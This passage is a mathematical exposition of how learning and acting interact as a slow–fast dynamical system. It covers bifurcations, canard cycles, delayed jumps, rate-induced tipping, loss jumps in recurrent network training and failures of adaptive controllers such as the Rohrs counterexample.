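The product of the eigenvalues is ε, which is positive, and their sum is 1 − 3r². The equilibrium is therefore stable when |r| > 0.577 and unstable when |r| < 0.577, for every positive ε.

With r = 0.8, the learner settles at its target, with θ = −0.288. With r = 0.3, it cannot settle, because neither habit produces that value. In the upper habit, x is above the target, so learning lowers θ until it reaches −0.385. There the habit vanishes and behaviour drops to about −1.155. Now x is below the target, so learning raises θ to 0.385, where behaviour jumps back up to 1.155 and the cycle repeats. At any positive ε, each jump comes slightly after the fold. Slowing the learning lengthens the cycle without stopping it, and as ε shrinks, the cycle's length approaches 1.8/ε, with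 about two thirds of it in the upper habit.

An observer would see long periods of nearly steady behaviour with abrupt switches between them. Since θ returns to the same value after each cycle, r − x averages to zero over each cycle, so the mean of x is exactly 0.3. Someone who checked only the mean would conclude that the agent had learned its task, though x passes through 0.3 only briefly during each jump.

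Slow switching can also occur without learning. Taher, Avitabile and Desroches (2021), in *Bursting in a next generation neural mass model with synaptic dynamics*, describe a model of a neural population that, for some constant input currents, can rest at either a low or a high firing rate. A slowly oscillating current drives the population around a loop similar to the one in model A. The neurons do not affect this current, whereas the loop in model A depends on behaviour feeding back into θ and stops if learning stops.

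The change from settling to cycling in model A is a Hopf bifurcation at a fold of the frozen system. The determinant formula does not apply there, because f_x is zero and has no inverse. But det J is still ε, so the equilibrium still exists and only its stability changes.

Mathematicians call this a singular Hopf bifurcation. *Rigorous Enclosures of a Slow Manifold* (2012) defines it as a Hopf bifurcation within a distance of order ε from a fold and adds that it is generic. With one fast and one slow variable, the eigenvalues add up to f_x + εg_θ. This sum passes through zero at the Hopf bifurcation, where f_x = −εg_θ, so the bifurcation is close to the fold if ε is small. In model A, g_θ is zero, so the bifurcation and the fold coincide exactly.

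At the threshold, small disturbances in model A oscillate with frequency √ε. If ε is 0.0001, one oscillation takes about 630 units of time, which is much longer than behaviour takes to settle and much shorter than learning takes. Guckenheimer and Meerkamp (2011), in *Unfoldings of singular Hopf bifurcation*, identify this intermediate speed as the distinguishing feature of the singular case.

The cycle starts small, but with one fast and one slow variable it can grow to full size within a tiny range of r. Mathematicians call this a canard explosion. In model A with ε = 0.01, it happens near r = 0.5766, only 0.0007 inside the fold. An engineer lowering the target in steps of 0.01 would probably never see a small cycle.

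Other systems can behave differently at the same kind of threshold. *Normal form for singular Bautin bifurcation in a slow-fast system* (2023) studies a predator–prey model with an S-shaped critical manifold, in which the Hopf bifurcation at the fold can change from supercritical to subcritical. In the subcritical case, there is no small stable cycle to give warning. For systems with two slow variables, Guckenheimer and Meerkamp describe paths that make several small oscillations near the equilibrium, jump to another sheet of the manifold, and later return. An agent with more than one learned parameter could therefore alternate between small and large oscillations.

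### Model B: one stable behaviour, two outcomes of training

dx/dt = −x + tanh(βθ)

dθ/dt = ε(x − λθ)

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The constant β sets how strongly the parameter drives behaviour, and λ sets how quickly the parameter decays. Behaviour strengthens the parameter that produced it, as repeating an action strengthens a habit.

For each fixed θ, behaviour has one rest state, tanh(βθ), and returns to it at rate 1. This is true for every β, so the frozen system never bifurcates. The reduced learning equation is

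dθ/dt = ε(tanh(βθ) − λθ)

If β is less than λ, decay is stronger than reinforcement and θ always returns to 0. If β is greater than λ, reinforcement is stronger near 0, and θ moves to one of two stable values, one on either side of 0. With λ = 1 and β = 2, these are about 0.957 and −0.957. This change from one stable equilibrium to two is a supercritical pitchfork bifurcation.

In the full system, the determinant at θ = 0 is ε(λ − β), so the split occurs at β = λ whatever the learning rate. The eigenvalues add up to −1 − ελ, which is always negative, so a Hopf bifurcation is impossible. This sum is the same at every point of the plane, so a theorem of Ivar Bendixson excludes cycles of any size.

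The value of ε can affect which outcome the agent reaches, but not which outcomes exist. For example, suppose λ = 1, β = 2 and the agent starts at x = 1, θ = −0.5. With ε = 0.01, behaviour quickly falls to match the negative θ, and θ ends at −0.957. With ε = 1, the positive initial behaviour pulls θ above zero before behaviour has adjusted, and θ ends at 0.957.

In any single run, behaviour changes smoothly and then stops changing. An observer would have to compare several runs to see that agents trained by the same rule on the same task end up doing opposite things.

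The symmetry in this model is a simplification. Kuehn includes the pitchfork only under extra assumptions such as symmetry, and a small bias in learning turns it into a fold. Suppose dθ/dt = ε(x − λθ + 0.1) with λ = 1. As β increases from a low value, an agent with a positive θ drifts upwards and never reaches a bifurcation. The negative outcome appears separately, when β reaches about 1.37, with no visible effect on the positive agent's behaviour. If β later fell below this value, the negative outcome would disappear, and an agent there would move all the way to the positive one. It would move at the speed of learning, so its behaviour would change gradually rather than jump as in model A.

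### Model C: a stable agent and a stable learner that oscillate together

dx/dt = −x + θ

dy/dt = −y + x

dθ/dt = ε(r − y)

The new variable y is a smoothed measurement of behaviour, such as a running average of recent scores. Like x, it belongs to the fast part of the system. Learning corrects θ using y rather than the behaviour itself.

With θ fixed, x settles at θ and y follows it. Both frozen eigenvalues are −1, whatever θ is. The reduced learning equation is dθ/dt = ε(r − θ), which always converges to the target. Neither part can bifurcate. But the eigenvalues of the full system satisfy

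s³ + 2s² + s + ε = 0

The Routh–Hurwitz criterion implies that all roots of a cubic of this form have negative real parts exactly when 2 × 1 is greater than ε, so the learner is stable below ε = 2 and unstable above it. At ε = 2 the equation factors into (s + 2)(s² + 1) = 0, so two eigenvalues are ±i and the system oscillates with a period of about 6.3.

| ε | What small disturbances do |
|---|---|
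| Below 0.148 (4/27) | Die away without oscillating |
| 1 | Oscillate, shrinking to about 36% of their size each cycle |
| 2 | Oscillate at constant size |
| 3 | Oscillate, growing by about 60% each cycle |

Delay causes this instability. At the critical frequency, behaviour lags the parameter by an eighth of a cycle, the measurement lags behaviour by another eighth, and accumulating the corrections in θ adds a quarter. Each correction therefore arrives half a cycle late and increases the error it should reduce. The two-variable toy learner that overshot its goal had no separate measurement, so its total lag stayed below half a cycle and its oscillations always died away. Training on data collected under older parameters can add a lag similar to that of measurement.

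At ε = 3, model C swings more and more widely around the target, and each swing lasts only five or six times as long as behaviour takes to settle. This helps distinguish model C from model A, where a cycle lasts about as long as learning.

Harnack, Pelko and colleagues (2015), in *Stability of Neuronal Networks with Homeostatic Regulation*, analysed almost the same loop in a neuron that adjusts its firing threshold to keep its activity near a set level. Their slow variable is this threshold, not a connection weight. Activity responds with time constant τ₁, a sensor averages it with time constant τ₂, and the threshold integrates the error with time constant τ₃. If the neuron's response has slope α, the loop is stable when

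τ₃ > ατ₁τ₂/(τ₁ + τ₂)

Setting α, τ₁ and τ₂ to 1 and τ₃ to 1/ε gives the stability condition ε < 2, as in model C. With the paper's time constants of 10 milliseconds for the activity and 50 milliseconds for the sensor, a single neuron is stable if τ₃ exceeds about 8 milliseconds, but τ₃ must be at least 220 milliseconds to avoid even damped oscillations.

Networks need slower regulation than single neurons, because neurons that excite one another take longer to settle. Harnack and colleagues simulated a network that was stable without regulation but oscillated persistently once its neurons regulated themselves. In their analysis, the time constant of regulation, τ₃, must be at least 4.8 seconds for a network that settles in 1 second, and at least 50 seconds for one that settles in 10.

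They found that adding stages to the feedback loop usually makes it less stable, even though it also makes the feedback slower. A slow stage inside the loop delays the correction, whereas a slow final integrator makes each correction small. The review *Models of Metaplasticity* describes a similar problem in models of synaptic scaling, where neurons adjust their connections to reach a target firing rate. If the estimate of the firing rate is slow, the weights can become unstable or oscillate widely. Averaging scores over a longer period to make learning steadier could therefore make it less stable.

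### How saturation bounds the oscillation

In model C as written, the swings at ε = 3 grow without limit, which no real agent could do. Suppose that learning responds to large errors less than proportionally:

dθ/dt = ε tanh(r − y)

Near the target, tanh(r − y) is almost equal to r − y, so the equilibrium still loses stability at ε = 2. But θ can no longer change faster than ε. After the initial transient, behaviour therefore trails θ by at most ε, and the measurement trails behaviour by at most another ε. If θ is more than 2ε above the target, y is also above the target, and learning lowers θ. The same reasoning applies below the target, so θ eventually stays within 2ε of r.

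The size of the swings can be estimated with a standard approximation that treats the oscillation as a sine wave. For large swings, tanh reduces the average strength of the correction, and the growth stops when the effective learning rate has fallen to 2. At ε = 3, the observer would then see a steady oscillation in which y swings about 1.5 to either side of the target, still with a period of about 6.3.

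Saturation limits the size of the oscillations but does not stabilise the equilibrium. In the work of Harnack and colleagues, limits on the firing rate likewise produce strong sustained oscillations. Other nonlinearities can make the equilibrium harder to stabilise. In their simulations of spiking neurons, a τ₃ of 64 milliseconds should have been enough according to the linear formula, but the network needed about 240. The neurons' response curve became steeper at higher activity, so larger disturbances met stronger feedback than the formula assumed.

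### Coupled instability with only two variables

Model C needs its extra variable because its learning rule does not contain θ. With one fast and one slow variable, the eigenvalues add up to f_x + εg_θ. If the frozen system is stable, f_x is negative, so the sum can become positive only if g_θ is positive. A positive g_θ means that a larger θ makes θ grow even when behaviour stays the same, and only the response of behaviour holds it back, which happens too late if learning is too fast.

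One of Fiez and Ratliff's games contains such a pair. In the notation used here, with their scale constant set to 1, half of the game is

dx/dt = −x/2 − θ

dθ/dt = ε(θ + x)

With θ fixed, x settles at −2θ. Substituting this gives dθ/dt = −εθ, so the reduced equation is stable too. The full system nevertheless becomes unstable when ε exceeds 1/2. Players who learn at equal speed spiral away from the equilibrium, but they would reach it if the fast player learned more than twice as quickly as the slow one.

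A well-known model of synaptic learning has the same structure. The Bienenstock–Cooper–Munro (BCM) rule strengthens an active connection when the neuron's activity is above a threshold and weakens it when activity is below. The threshold itself moves, following an average of the squared activity. For a neuron with one constant input of 1, activity equals the weight θ. If x stands for the threshold, the equations are

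dx/dt = θ² − x

dθ/dt = εθ(θ − x)

At the equilibrium x = θ = 1, f_x is −1 and g_θ is 1, so stability is lost at ε = 1. Udeigwe, Munro and Ermentrout (2017) observe in *Emergent Dynamical Properties of the BCM Learning Rule* that earlier analyses usually made the threshold change faster than the weights. This choice hides the instability. Udeigwe, Ermentrout and Munro (2013) report in *Oscillations and chaos in the dynamics of the BCM learning rule* that complex dynamics become possible when the threshold and weights have similar timescales.

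### What a test on a frozen copy could reveal

Suppose a tester copies an agent, stops the copy from learning, and studies its behaviour. Of the three models, only A has a bifurcation that this test could find directly. A small disturbance at a single θ shows only that the current habit is stable. The tester needs a large disturbance to find the other habit, and a series of copies with different values of θ to find the folds.

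Even then, the frozen copies would not show whether the live agent settles or cycles, because that depends on the target r, which appears only in the learning equation. At any given θ, learners with r = 0.3 and r = 0.8 have identical frozen copies.

In model B, every frozen copy on either side of the bifurcation has one rest state and recovers from disturbances at the same rate. A tester could find the bifurcation either by comparing copies from many finished training runs or by measuring settled behaviour at many values of θ and putting the results into the learning rule. The second method amounts to building the reduced equation.

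In model C, the frozen copy is falsely reassuring. Even if the tester copies the agent in the middle of a violent swing, the copy settles to within a few per cent in about five units of time. A tester can measure the delay by nudging θ in the copy and recording how y responds. Calculating the threshold of 2 from this response also requires the learning rule and its speed, which the tester cannot determine by observing the copy.

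A frozen copy can also look worse than the live agent. *Automated tuning of bifurcations via feedback* (Moreau, Sontag and Arcak, 2018) models neural activity x with dx/dt = (θ − θ₀)x, where θ is the strength of positive feedback and θ₀ is the rate at which activity decays without it. Activity dies out if θ is below θ₀, grows without limit if θ is above θ₀, and stays constant if the two are equal. Constant activity lets a neural circuit hold a memory, but it requires θ to be tuned exactly to θ₀.

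A simple rule can provably tune θ to θ₀ without containing the value of θ₀. The rule raises θ when activity is low, lowers it when activity is high, and includes a restoring term that increases with θ. If an equilibrium exists and activity starts above zero, θ converges to θ₀. The proof still holds if the rule is multiplied by any positive ε. An agent that keeps learning therefore returns to its equilibrium after a disturbance, while a copy with θ fixed at θ₀ stays wherever the disturbance leaves it. In the fixed copy, f_x is zero, so there is no isolated rest state from which to derive a reduced equation.

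Fiez and Ratliff give a more extreme case, in which the frozen system and the reduced equation are both unstable and the coupled system is stable. Half of that game, scaled as before, is

dx/dt = x/4 + θ/2

dθ/dt = −ε(θ + x)/2

With θ fixed, x diverges from its rest state, −2θ. Substituting this unstable rest state into the learning equation gives dθ/dt = εθ/2, so θ also diverges. Yet the coupled system is stable when ε > 1/2, because learning reverses each departure before it grows large. Slowing learning below this threshold would destabilise the agent. In the game, that instability is an advantage because the point is not a solution for the players. But an engineer who wanted an agent to stay at such a point would have to keep it learning quickly.

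## What happens when learning carries behaviour through a bifurcation

As learning progresses, it may bring θ to a value where behaviour takes arbitrarily long to recover from disturbances, which breaks Tikhonov's condition of uniform stability. Near such a value, the timescale separation fails however small ε is.

### Late jumps at a fold

A local model of a fold shows what happens:

dx/dt = θ + x²

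dθ/dt = ε

While θ is negative, the frozen system has a stable rest state at −√(−θ) and an unstable one at √(−θ). They meet at the fold, θ = 0, and for positive θ there is no rest state. Small disturbances to the stable state die away at rate 2√(−θ), which falls to zero at the fold. Physicists call this critical slowing down.

Suppose ε = 0.001. At θ = −1, a disturbance fades in about 0.5 units of time, and learning takes 1,000 units to reach the fold. At θ = −0.01, a disturbance fades in about 5 units, and learning takes 10 units to reach the fold. Behaviour has become almost as slow as learning, which still moves at the same speed.

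A change of units shows how late the jump comes. Measure θ in units of ε^(2/3), x in units of ε^(1/3) and time in units of ε^(−1/3), and write Θ, X and s for the results. Then ε drops out of the equations, which become dX/ds = Θ + X² and dΘ/ds = 1. The solution that begins on the stable state is X = Ai′(−Θ)/Ai(−Θ), where Ai is the Airy function, a standard function that decays on one side of zero and oscillates on the other. X goes to infinity where Ai(−Θ) first equals zero, at Θ ≈ 2.34. In the original units, behaviour escapes at

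θ ≈ 2.34 ε^(2/3)

which is about 0.023 when ε = 0.001. Learning takes 23 units of time to get there from the fold. If learning is a thousand times slower, θ overshoots the fold by only 0.00023, but the jump comes 234 units of time after it. So slower learning brings the jump closer to the fold in θ and further from it in time.

The reduction also becomes less accurate as the system approaches the fold. Behaviour's lag behind its settled state grows from order ε away from the fold to order ε^(1/3) at the fold. With ε = 0.001, x is about −0.073 when its settled value reaches 0, so the lag is about 73 times ε.

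In this model x runs off to infinity because it has no other attractor to move to. An agent with another attractor would usually move to it, as the learner that cycled between two habits did. *Control of Dynamic Hopf Bifurcations* (Berglund, 1999) considers a machine whose properties change slowly as it ages, and warns that a jump at a fold may be catastrophic for the machine. Behaviour usually changes less abruptly at a pitchfork, because it can follow one of the new stable rest states.

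### Delayed oscillation at a Hopf point

The delay can be much longer at a Hopf bifurcation of the frozen system. Suppose that small disturbances grow at rate θ while oscillating with frequency ω, and that dθ/dt = ε again. Between a negative starting value θ₀ and a later value θ, learning multiplies the size of a disturbance by

e^((θ² − θ₀²)/(2ε))

The disturbance shrinks until θ = 0, where the rest state becomes unstable, and returns to its original size only at θ = −θ₀. An agent that starts at θ₀ = −0.5 therefore stays close to the rest state until θ reaches about 0.5. This exit point does not depend on ε, so slower learning does not move it closer to the bifurcation.

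The general result is due to Anatoly Neishtadt. Berglund explains that starting earlier lengthens the delay only up to a maximum, called the buffer time, which equals ω in his example. With ω = 1, an agent that starts at θ₀ = −3 has a guaranteed delay only up to about θ = 1.

The oscillation is already large when it appears. In the standard model of a Hopf bifurcation that creates a stable cycle, the cycle has radius √θ, so an agent that leaves the rest state at θ = 0.5 moves to a cycle of radius about 0.7. Without the delay, its swings would have grown gradually from zero. A copy of the agent frozen at θ = 0.3 would start to oscillate after a slight nudge, even though the live agent still looked steady at that point.

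Noise shortens the delay considerably. In the example that starts at −0.5, with ε = 0.001, the original disturbance has shrunk by a factor of about 10^54 by the time θ reaches 0, so almost any noise is larger than what remains. A disturbance of size 0.001 at θ = 0 would grow to size 1 by θ ≈ 0.12. Training on random samples should therefore remove much of the delay. Berglund's statement that the delay survives smooth deterministic perturbations does not cover random sampling.

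He also designed a feedback control that removes the delay. It reduces the frequency of oscillation to zero at the bifurcation, which also reduces the buffer time to zero. Making the rest state more stable would only postpone the bifurcation. With this control, behaviour moves gradually to a new rest state, at a distance proportional to √θ from the old one, and an engineer can detect the change before large swings begin.

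### Rate-induced tipping

Behaviour can also break away when the frozen system has no bifurcation at all. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, gave this effect its first detailed treatment, with the climate as their application. They called it R-tipping, to distinguish it from tipping caused by a bifurcation or by noise. One of their models, in the notation used here, is

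dx/dt = (x + θ)² − μ

dθ/dt = v

where μ is positive. For every fixed θ, the frozen system has a stable rest state at −θ − √μ and an unstable one at −θ + √μ. Changing θ slides both states along without altering the distance between them, and the settling rate is always 2√μ. A tester who examined frozen copies at every value of θ would find the same stable system each time.

Let y = x + θ, which measures behaviour relative to the moving rest states. Then

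dy/dt = y² − (μ − v)

Learning at speed v has the same effect as reducing μ by v. If v is less than μ, behaviour can follow its moving rest state with a constant lag, at y = −√(μ − v). The system in y has a fold at v = μ, and above that speed behaviour escapes from every starting point.

Behaviour escapes at a lower speed if the agent starts away from its settled state, with y at a value y₀ between 0 and √μ. It then escapes once v exceeds μ − y₀². With μ = 1, an agent that starts on its settled state can follow at any speed below 1. One that starts at y₀ = 0.9, still inside the basin of the frozen system, can follow only at speeds below 0.19.

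Estimating the limit from the settling rate alone gives v = 4μ, which is four times too high. At that speed, the predicted lag of v/(2√μ) equals the distance to the edge of the basin, 2√μ. The true limit is v = μ, because the pull towards the rest state weakens with distance.

Tipping depends on how fast the settled behaviour moves as θ changes. In this model, it requires θ to move about as fast as behaviour settles. But Ashwin and colleagues point out that a parameter speed of order ε can be enough if a change in θ moves the settled state 1/ε times as far.

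In the model, θ rises at the same speed regardless of x. A real learner might slow down as behaviour falls behind, or speed up if larger errors produce larger updates. Its training might also stop early enough for behaviour to recover. With μ = 1 and v = 1.01, an agent that starts on its settled state takes about 29 units of time to leave the basin of the frozen system, and it recovers if learning stops before then. It spends most of that time near y = 0, where the two rest states for y have only just vanished. Motion there is still very slow, and such a region is called a ghost.

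### How a bifurcation affects the training loss

Researchers have looked for bifurcations in the training of recurrent neural networks (RNNs), whose units feed their activity back to one another. Here x is the units' activity during a trial and θ is the weights. In most of these experiments, activity restarts at every trial and the weights change only between trials, so each trial is an exact run of the frozen system and a late jump cannot build up from one update to the next. Critical slowing down still matters because a trial can end before the activity settles.

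In the fold model, settled behaviour is −√(−θ), and its sensitivity to θ is 1/(2√(−θ)), which grows without limit as θ approaches 0. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to that weight's effect on the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, so it can make a huge update just as behaviour is about to jump.

In *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (2023), Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues credit Kenji Doya with recognising the problem in 1992. By their account, he showed that even a one-unit network can pass through a fold bifurcation while training adjusts a parameter. The loss may then jump, and the target may be impossible to reach.

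Suppose a unit follows dx/dt = −x + tanh(2x + θ) and should learn to hold its output x at 0. If x starts negative, raising θ to about 0.53 brings its settled value up to −0.71. Raising θ slightly further makes x jump to 0.99, and the squared error rises from 0.50 to 0.97. No value of θ makes an output of 0 stable.

Eisenmann and colleagues proved that, for a class of networks with rectified linear units (which transmit positive activity and block negative activity), the gradient of the loss grows without limit near one kind of bifurcation. In this bifurcation, a stable rest state or cycle moves off to infinity as one of its eigenvalues approaches 1, the edge of stability for a network that runs in discrete steps. A single active unit with x(t+1) = ax(t) + 1 shows why the gradient grows. Its activity settles at 1/(1 − a), and the sensitivity of that value to the weight a is 1/(1 − a)², which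 is 100 at a = 0.9 and 10,000 at a = 0.99.

In their other theorem, they conclude that the gradient vanishes when a rest state or cycle changes its behaviour on reaching the border where a unit switches on or off. In a network with one unit, the gradient for the recurrent weight does vanish, because the weight multiplies an activity of zero, but the gradient for the unit's constant input does not. The theorem as worded covers every parameter, so it seems to need a narrower reading.

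Eisenmann and colleagues claim only that these bifurcations often cause jumps in the loss. They report that cliffs in the loss closely follow bifurcation curves, and that generalised teacher forcing, a method that pulls the network's state towards the data during training, eliminates some kinds of bifurcation. In the earlier work they review, Rehmer and Kroll saw large gradients at bifurcations, but Ribeiro and colleagues found no link between bifurcations and jumps in performance.

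### Abrupt learning near a bifurcation

Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, showed that learning can be abrupt without any bifurcation. Their basic model is the fold equation, dx/dt = θ + x², with θ above zero, so the frozen system has no rest state. The task is to output 0 until time T and then 1 until time 2T. Each trial starts at x = 0, and the output switches on when x escapes, at time π/(2√θ). The correct parameter value is therefore θ* = π²/(4T²), at which x takes exactly T to pass the ghost, the slow region near x = 0.

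If the output switches on before 2T, the loss is the timing error, |T − π/(2√θ)|. Dinc and colleagues set T = 100 and started training at 10θ*, with a learning rate of 10^(−10). The loss began at about 68, declined slowly, and then dropped suddenly at around update 1,500. θ stayed positive throughout, so the system never gained or lost a rest state. The drop was sudden because the gradient is about 32 times as large near θ* as at the starting point.

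This steepness also limits the learning rate, to about 9 × 10^(−10) for T = 100. Above this limit, an update near the solution can push θ below θ*/4, where the output never switches on during the trial. The loss is constant there, so its gradient is zero and learning stops. An update of this size doubles the time x takes to escape, so learning is as fast as behaviour. Because θ*/4 is positive, training can get stuck without θ reaching the bifurcation at zero.

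The highest workable learning rate is proportional to T^(−5), where T is the delay the network has to learn, or to T^(−4) if the loss is averaged over the trial. Doubling the delay therefore cuts this rate by a factor of 32, or 16 with the averaged loss.

The researchers then trained networks of 100 neurons on the same task, with a delay of 100 milliseconds. They restricted the weights so that a single variable described the recurrent activity, which made rest states easy to count. In the network they examined, the loss dropped as a ghost formed, and the network had exactly one rest state after every pass through the training data. At a higher learning rate, the network did go through a fold and stopped learning.

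Networks often got stuck at high learning rates. Of 100 networks trained at such rates, 74 learned the task at some point, but 48 had stopped learning by the end. Dinc and colleagues got these 48 learning again by making the switch in the output more gradual, which gave gradient descent a small slope to follow.

Harder tasks produced bifurcations as well as ghosts. In one task, a network received one of two cues for 10 milliseconds and, after a 50-millisecond delay, had to report which one. A network whose activity could be described by two variables had two sudden drops in loss. At the first drop, a bifurcation gave it an attractor for each answer, but it answered too early. At the second, two ghosts formed and delayed the answers. In a network without restrictions on its weights, the main drop came with two new rest states, and a ghost appeared later. These studies examined only a few networks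 closely, so they show that sudden drops can occur with bifurcations or with ghosts, but not how common each kind is.

### Interference between tasks at a bifurcation

A bifurcation that helps a network with one task can make it worse at another. *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (Hazelden and Shea-Brown, 2026) attributes this to critical slowing down. A small weight change disturbs activity at every step of a trial. Away from a bifurcation these disturbances fade, but near one they persist and add up. In the simplest cases, the effect at step t is proportional to t, and its total size over a trial of T steps grows as T^(3/2), so doubling the trial's length makes the total about 2.8 times as large.

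Only the pattern of activity that is losing stability is amplified in this way, so near the bifurcation almost any weight update changes activity mainly along that pattern. The centre manifold in the paper's title is the low-dimensional surface on which this slow activity takes place.

Hazelden and Shea-Brown tested the theory in networks of 32 units with 1,056 weights and biases, each built to contain one of five kinds of bifurcation. They measured the effective number of directions in which weight changes could move activity. Close to the bifurcation, this number was between 1.00 and 1.07 for the four kinds that should have one direction, and 2.08 for the discrete-time version of a Hopf bifurcation, which should have two. The theory predicted the effects of weight changes with errors of 0.7% to 8.4%. These results strongly support the calculation, though the networks were designed to have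 a single isolated bifurcation.

The amplified direction determines which tasks improve. Let a_m measure how closely the error on task m lines up with this direction, and let a be the sum of these values over all tasks. The loss on task m then changes at the rate

−c a_m a

where c is positive. For example, suppose that one task has a value of 3 and another has −1, so a = 2. The first task's loss falls at rate 6c while the second's rises at rate 2c. Gradient descent still reduces the total loss, at the expense of the second task. A lower learning rate slows both changes equally, so it does not remove the conflict.

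In the main experiment, one network had to settle at one of two points from some starting states and follow an orbit from others. At around step 8,800, the loss for the points dropped suddenly, while the loss for the orbit rose and stayed high for much longer. The network eventually learned both, so the problem was not that it was too small. The formula correctly predicted whether most of the losses would rise or fall, but failed at some points where other directions also mattered.

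Rescaling the updates along the three most amplified directions removed the large swings in the loss, whereas rescaling along only one did not. Hazelden and Shea-Brown treat this only as supporting evidence, because they did not establish which bifurcation each direction came from.

### Whether a sudden drop in loss implies a bifurcation

The ghost model is a clear counterexample, since its loss collapses while the frozen system keeps the same number of rest states. *Learning-Induced Dynamical Transition in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Vaidya, 2026) describes the reverse, a network that passes through a bifurcation with no sudden improvement in its output.

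Vaidya's network has 5,000 neurons with fixed random connections of strength g = 1.3, which make its activity chaotic before learning. Unlike the networks trained in separate trials, it keeps running while it learns. Learning adjusts the output weights θ to bring the output to a constant target, and the output feeds back to all the neurons:

dθ_i/dt = (ε/N)(target − output) tanh(x_i)

Here N is the number of neurons and ε is 0.007, with time measured in units of a neuron's own time constant.

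As the output grows, the feedback pushes neurons towards the flat ends of the tanh curve, where they respond less to one another. Chaos ends when g² times the average squared slope of their response falls to 1. With g = 1.3, this happens when the output reaches 0.2 of its target. The learning rate affects when the output reaches this value, but not the value itself.

In simulations, the chaotic fluctuations disappeared at about this point and the output continued to rise smoothly. The squared error was still 64% of its initial value, so most of the improvement came after the bifurcation. The theory agreed well with the average of 33 runs, but only after Vaidya shifted each run in time so that they all reached 0.8 of the target at the same time. This alignment guarantees some of the agreement, and the theory does not predict when an individual run will start to learn.

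The separation in this network is also weaker than ε = 0.007 suggests. Chaotic activity takes 20 to 30 time units to lose its memory of earlier states, while learning takes about 140. The ratio is therefore nearer 0.2, but the slow–fast approximation still worked well.

Eisenmann and colleagues emphasise bifurcations as a cause of sudden drops in loss, while Dinc and colleagues argue that ghosts can produce the same drops without a bifurcation. Hazelden and Shea-Brown found that drops in their trained networks coincided with bifurcations, but they warn against assuming that every drop marks one, because other slow activity can amplify learning in a similar way. The theorems of Eisenmann and colleagues are compatible with the ghost model, because they show what certain bifurcations do to gradients and do not imply that every sudden drop needs a bifurcation.

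Determining which explanation applies to a particular network is harder. In the ghost model, the solution is only 0.00025 from the fold when T = 100, and a hundred times closer when T = 1,000. Every θ below θ*/4, whether positive or negative, gives the same output throughout a trial, so researchers cannot tell from the loss which side of the fold the network is on. They have to search for the rest states directly. In their unrestricted networks, Dinc and colleagues started this search from activity the network had produced, so they could have missed rest states elsewhere. The case for abrupt learning without a bifurcation is therefore strongest in models with one variable, where rest states can be counted reliably.

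## Adaptive controllers and plastic neural networks, where learning is as fast as acting

Adaptive controllers and plastic neural networks both learn while they act. Researchers in each field have analysed learning and acting together as one coupled system, and found failures they would have missed had they analysed the frozen system or the reduced learning equation instead.

### The error equations of adaptive control

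An adaptive controller adjusts its own parameters while it steers a machine, called the plant. Early work was on autopilots, because a fast aircraft meets conditions too varied for one fixed setting. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, describe the "MIT rule" of 1958, which moves each parameter in the direction that reduces the tracking error. This rule can become unstable if the adjustments lag too far behind the errors, so engineers later derived rules with stability proofs.

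Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, study one of the simplest. The plant is dx/dt = a_p x + u, where u is the command and a_p is unknown. The controller applies u = θx + r, where r is a reference signal, and tries to make x follow a model, dx_m/dt = −a x_m + r. The correct gain is θ* = −a − a_p. Let e = x − x_m be the tracking error and φ = θ − θ* the parameter error. If the plant is exactly as described, then

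de/dt = −ae + φx

dφ/dt = −μex

where μ is the adaptation gain. The quantity e² + φ²/μ changes at rate −2ae², so it never grows. Both errors therefore stay bounded for every positive μ, however fast the learning.

If x stays near a constant value X, these equations match those of the toy learner that overshot its goal, with ε = μX²/a². Doubling X quadruples ε, so the same controller can learn slowly in gentle flight and quickly in a violent manoeuvre.

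Real plants respond with extra lag, which the proof leaves out. Averaging can take it into account when μ is small. Suppose the reference makes x_m swing with amplitude A and frequency ω. Holding φ fixed while e settles, and then averaging the update, gives

dφ/dt = −μ(A²/2)R(ω)φ

near the correct gain. Here R(ω) is the part of the error's response that is in step with x_m. In the ideal plant it equals a/(a² + ω²), which is always positive. With extra lag, the response can fall more than a quarter of a cycle behind. R is then negative, and learning moves θ away from its correct value. If μ is large, φ changes while e is still settling, and the formula no longer applies.

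The formula also holds only when A is above zero. Without variation in the input, the error contains no information about φ, and θ can drift. Engineers therefore require persistent excitation, meaning the input keeps varying enough to distinguish every wrong combination of parameters from the right one. For example, a cruise control that always holds one speed cannot distinguish a weak engine from a headwind.

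Even slow learning with persistent excitation can be unstable. *On Periodic Solutions of Adaptive Systems* (Pomet, Coron and Praly, 1990) gives conditions for a slowly adapting controller to have a periodic solution, and further conditions for that solution to be stable or unstable.

### The Rohrs counterexample

In 1982 Charles Rohrs and colleagues showed that even the rules with stability proofs could fail on a plant with small disturbances and a little unmodelled lag. Apart from a scale factor, their plant was dx/dt = −x + v, where the actuator output v obeys v″ + 30v′ + 229v = 229u. The actuator responds about fifteen times as fast as the rest of the plant, so an engineer might well ignore it. The reference model had a = 3, which makes the correct gain θ* = −2.

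A simplified version of the failure, given here as an illustration, has a reference of zero and a small vibration in the measured output:

1. Since x_m is zero, the error equals the measured output y, and the rule becomes dθ/dt = −μy². The vibration can only lower θ.
2. A lower θ means stronger corrective feedback. In the first-order plant that the rule assumes, stronger feedback always damps disturbances faster.
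3. In the real plant, the response lags by half a cycle at a frequency of 16.1, so corrections at that frequency reinforce the vibration. The frozen system loses stability at θ ≈ −34.
4. The oscillation then grows, which increases y² and lowers θ even faster. Nothing in the rule reverses this.

If the vibration has amplitude 0.1 and frequency 16.1, θ takes about 1,900 units of time to reach −34 when μ = 1. With μ = 0.01, it takes a hundred times as long. Slower learning only postpones the failure, because the drift leads to a bifurcation of the frozen system.

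In the averaged equation, a reference that varies mainly at frequencies above about 4.7 also drives θ away from −2, because R(ω) is negative at those frequencies in this plant.

*Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) describes the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms. The calculation above supports the narrower conclusion that a rule can fail when its proof leaves out the real plant's lag.

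### Bursting

Some adaptive controllers run steadily for a long time, suddenly oscillate, and then recover on their own, which engineers call bursting. Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, attributes bursting to insufficient excitation and derives a limit on the worst-case performance of a wide class of algorithms.

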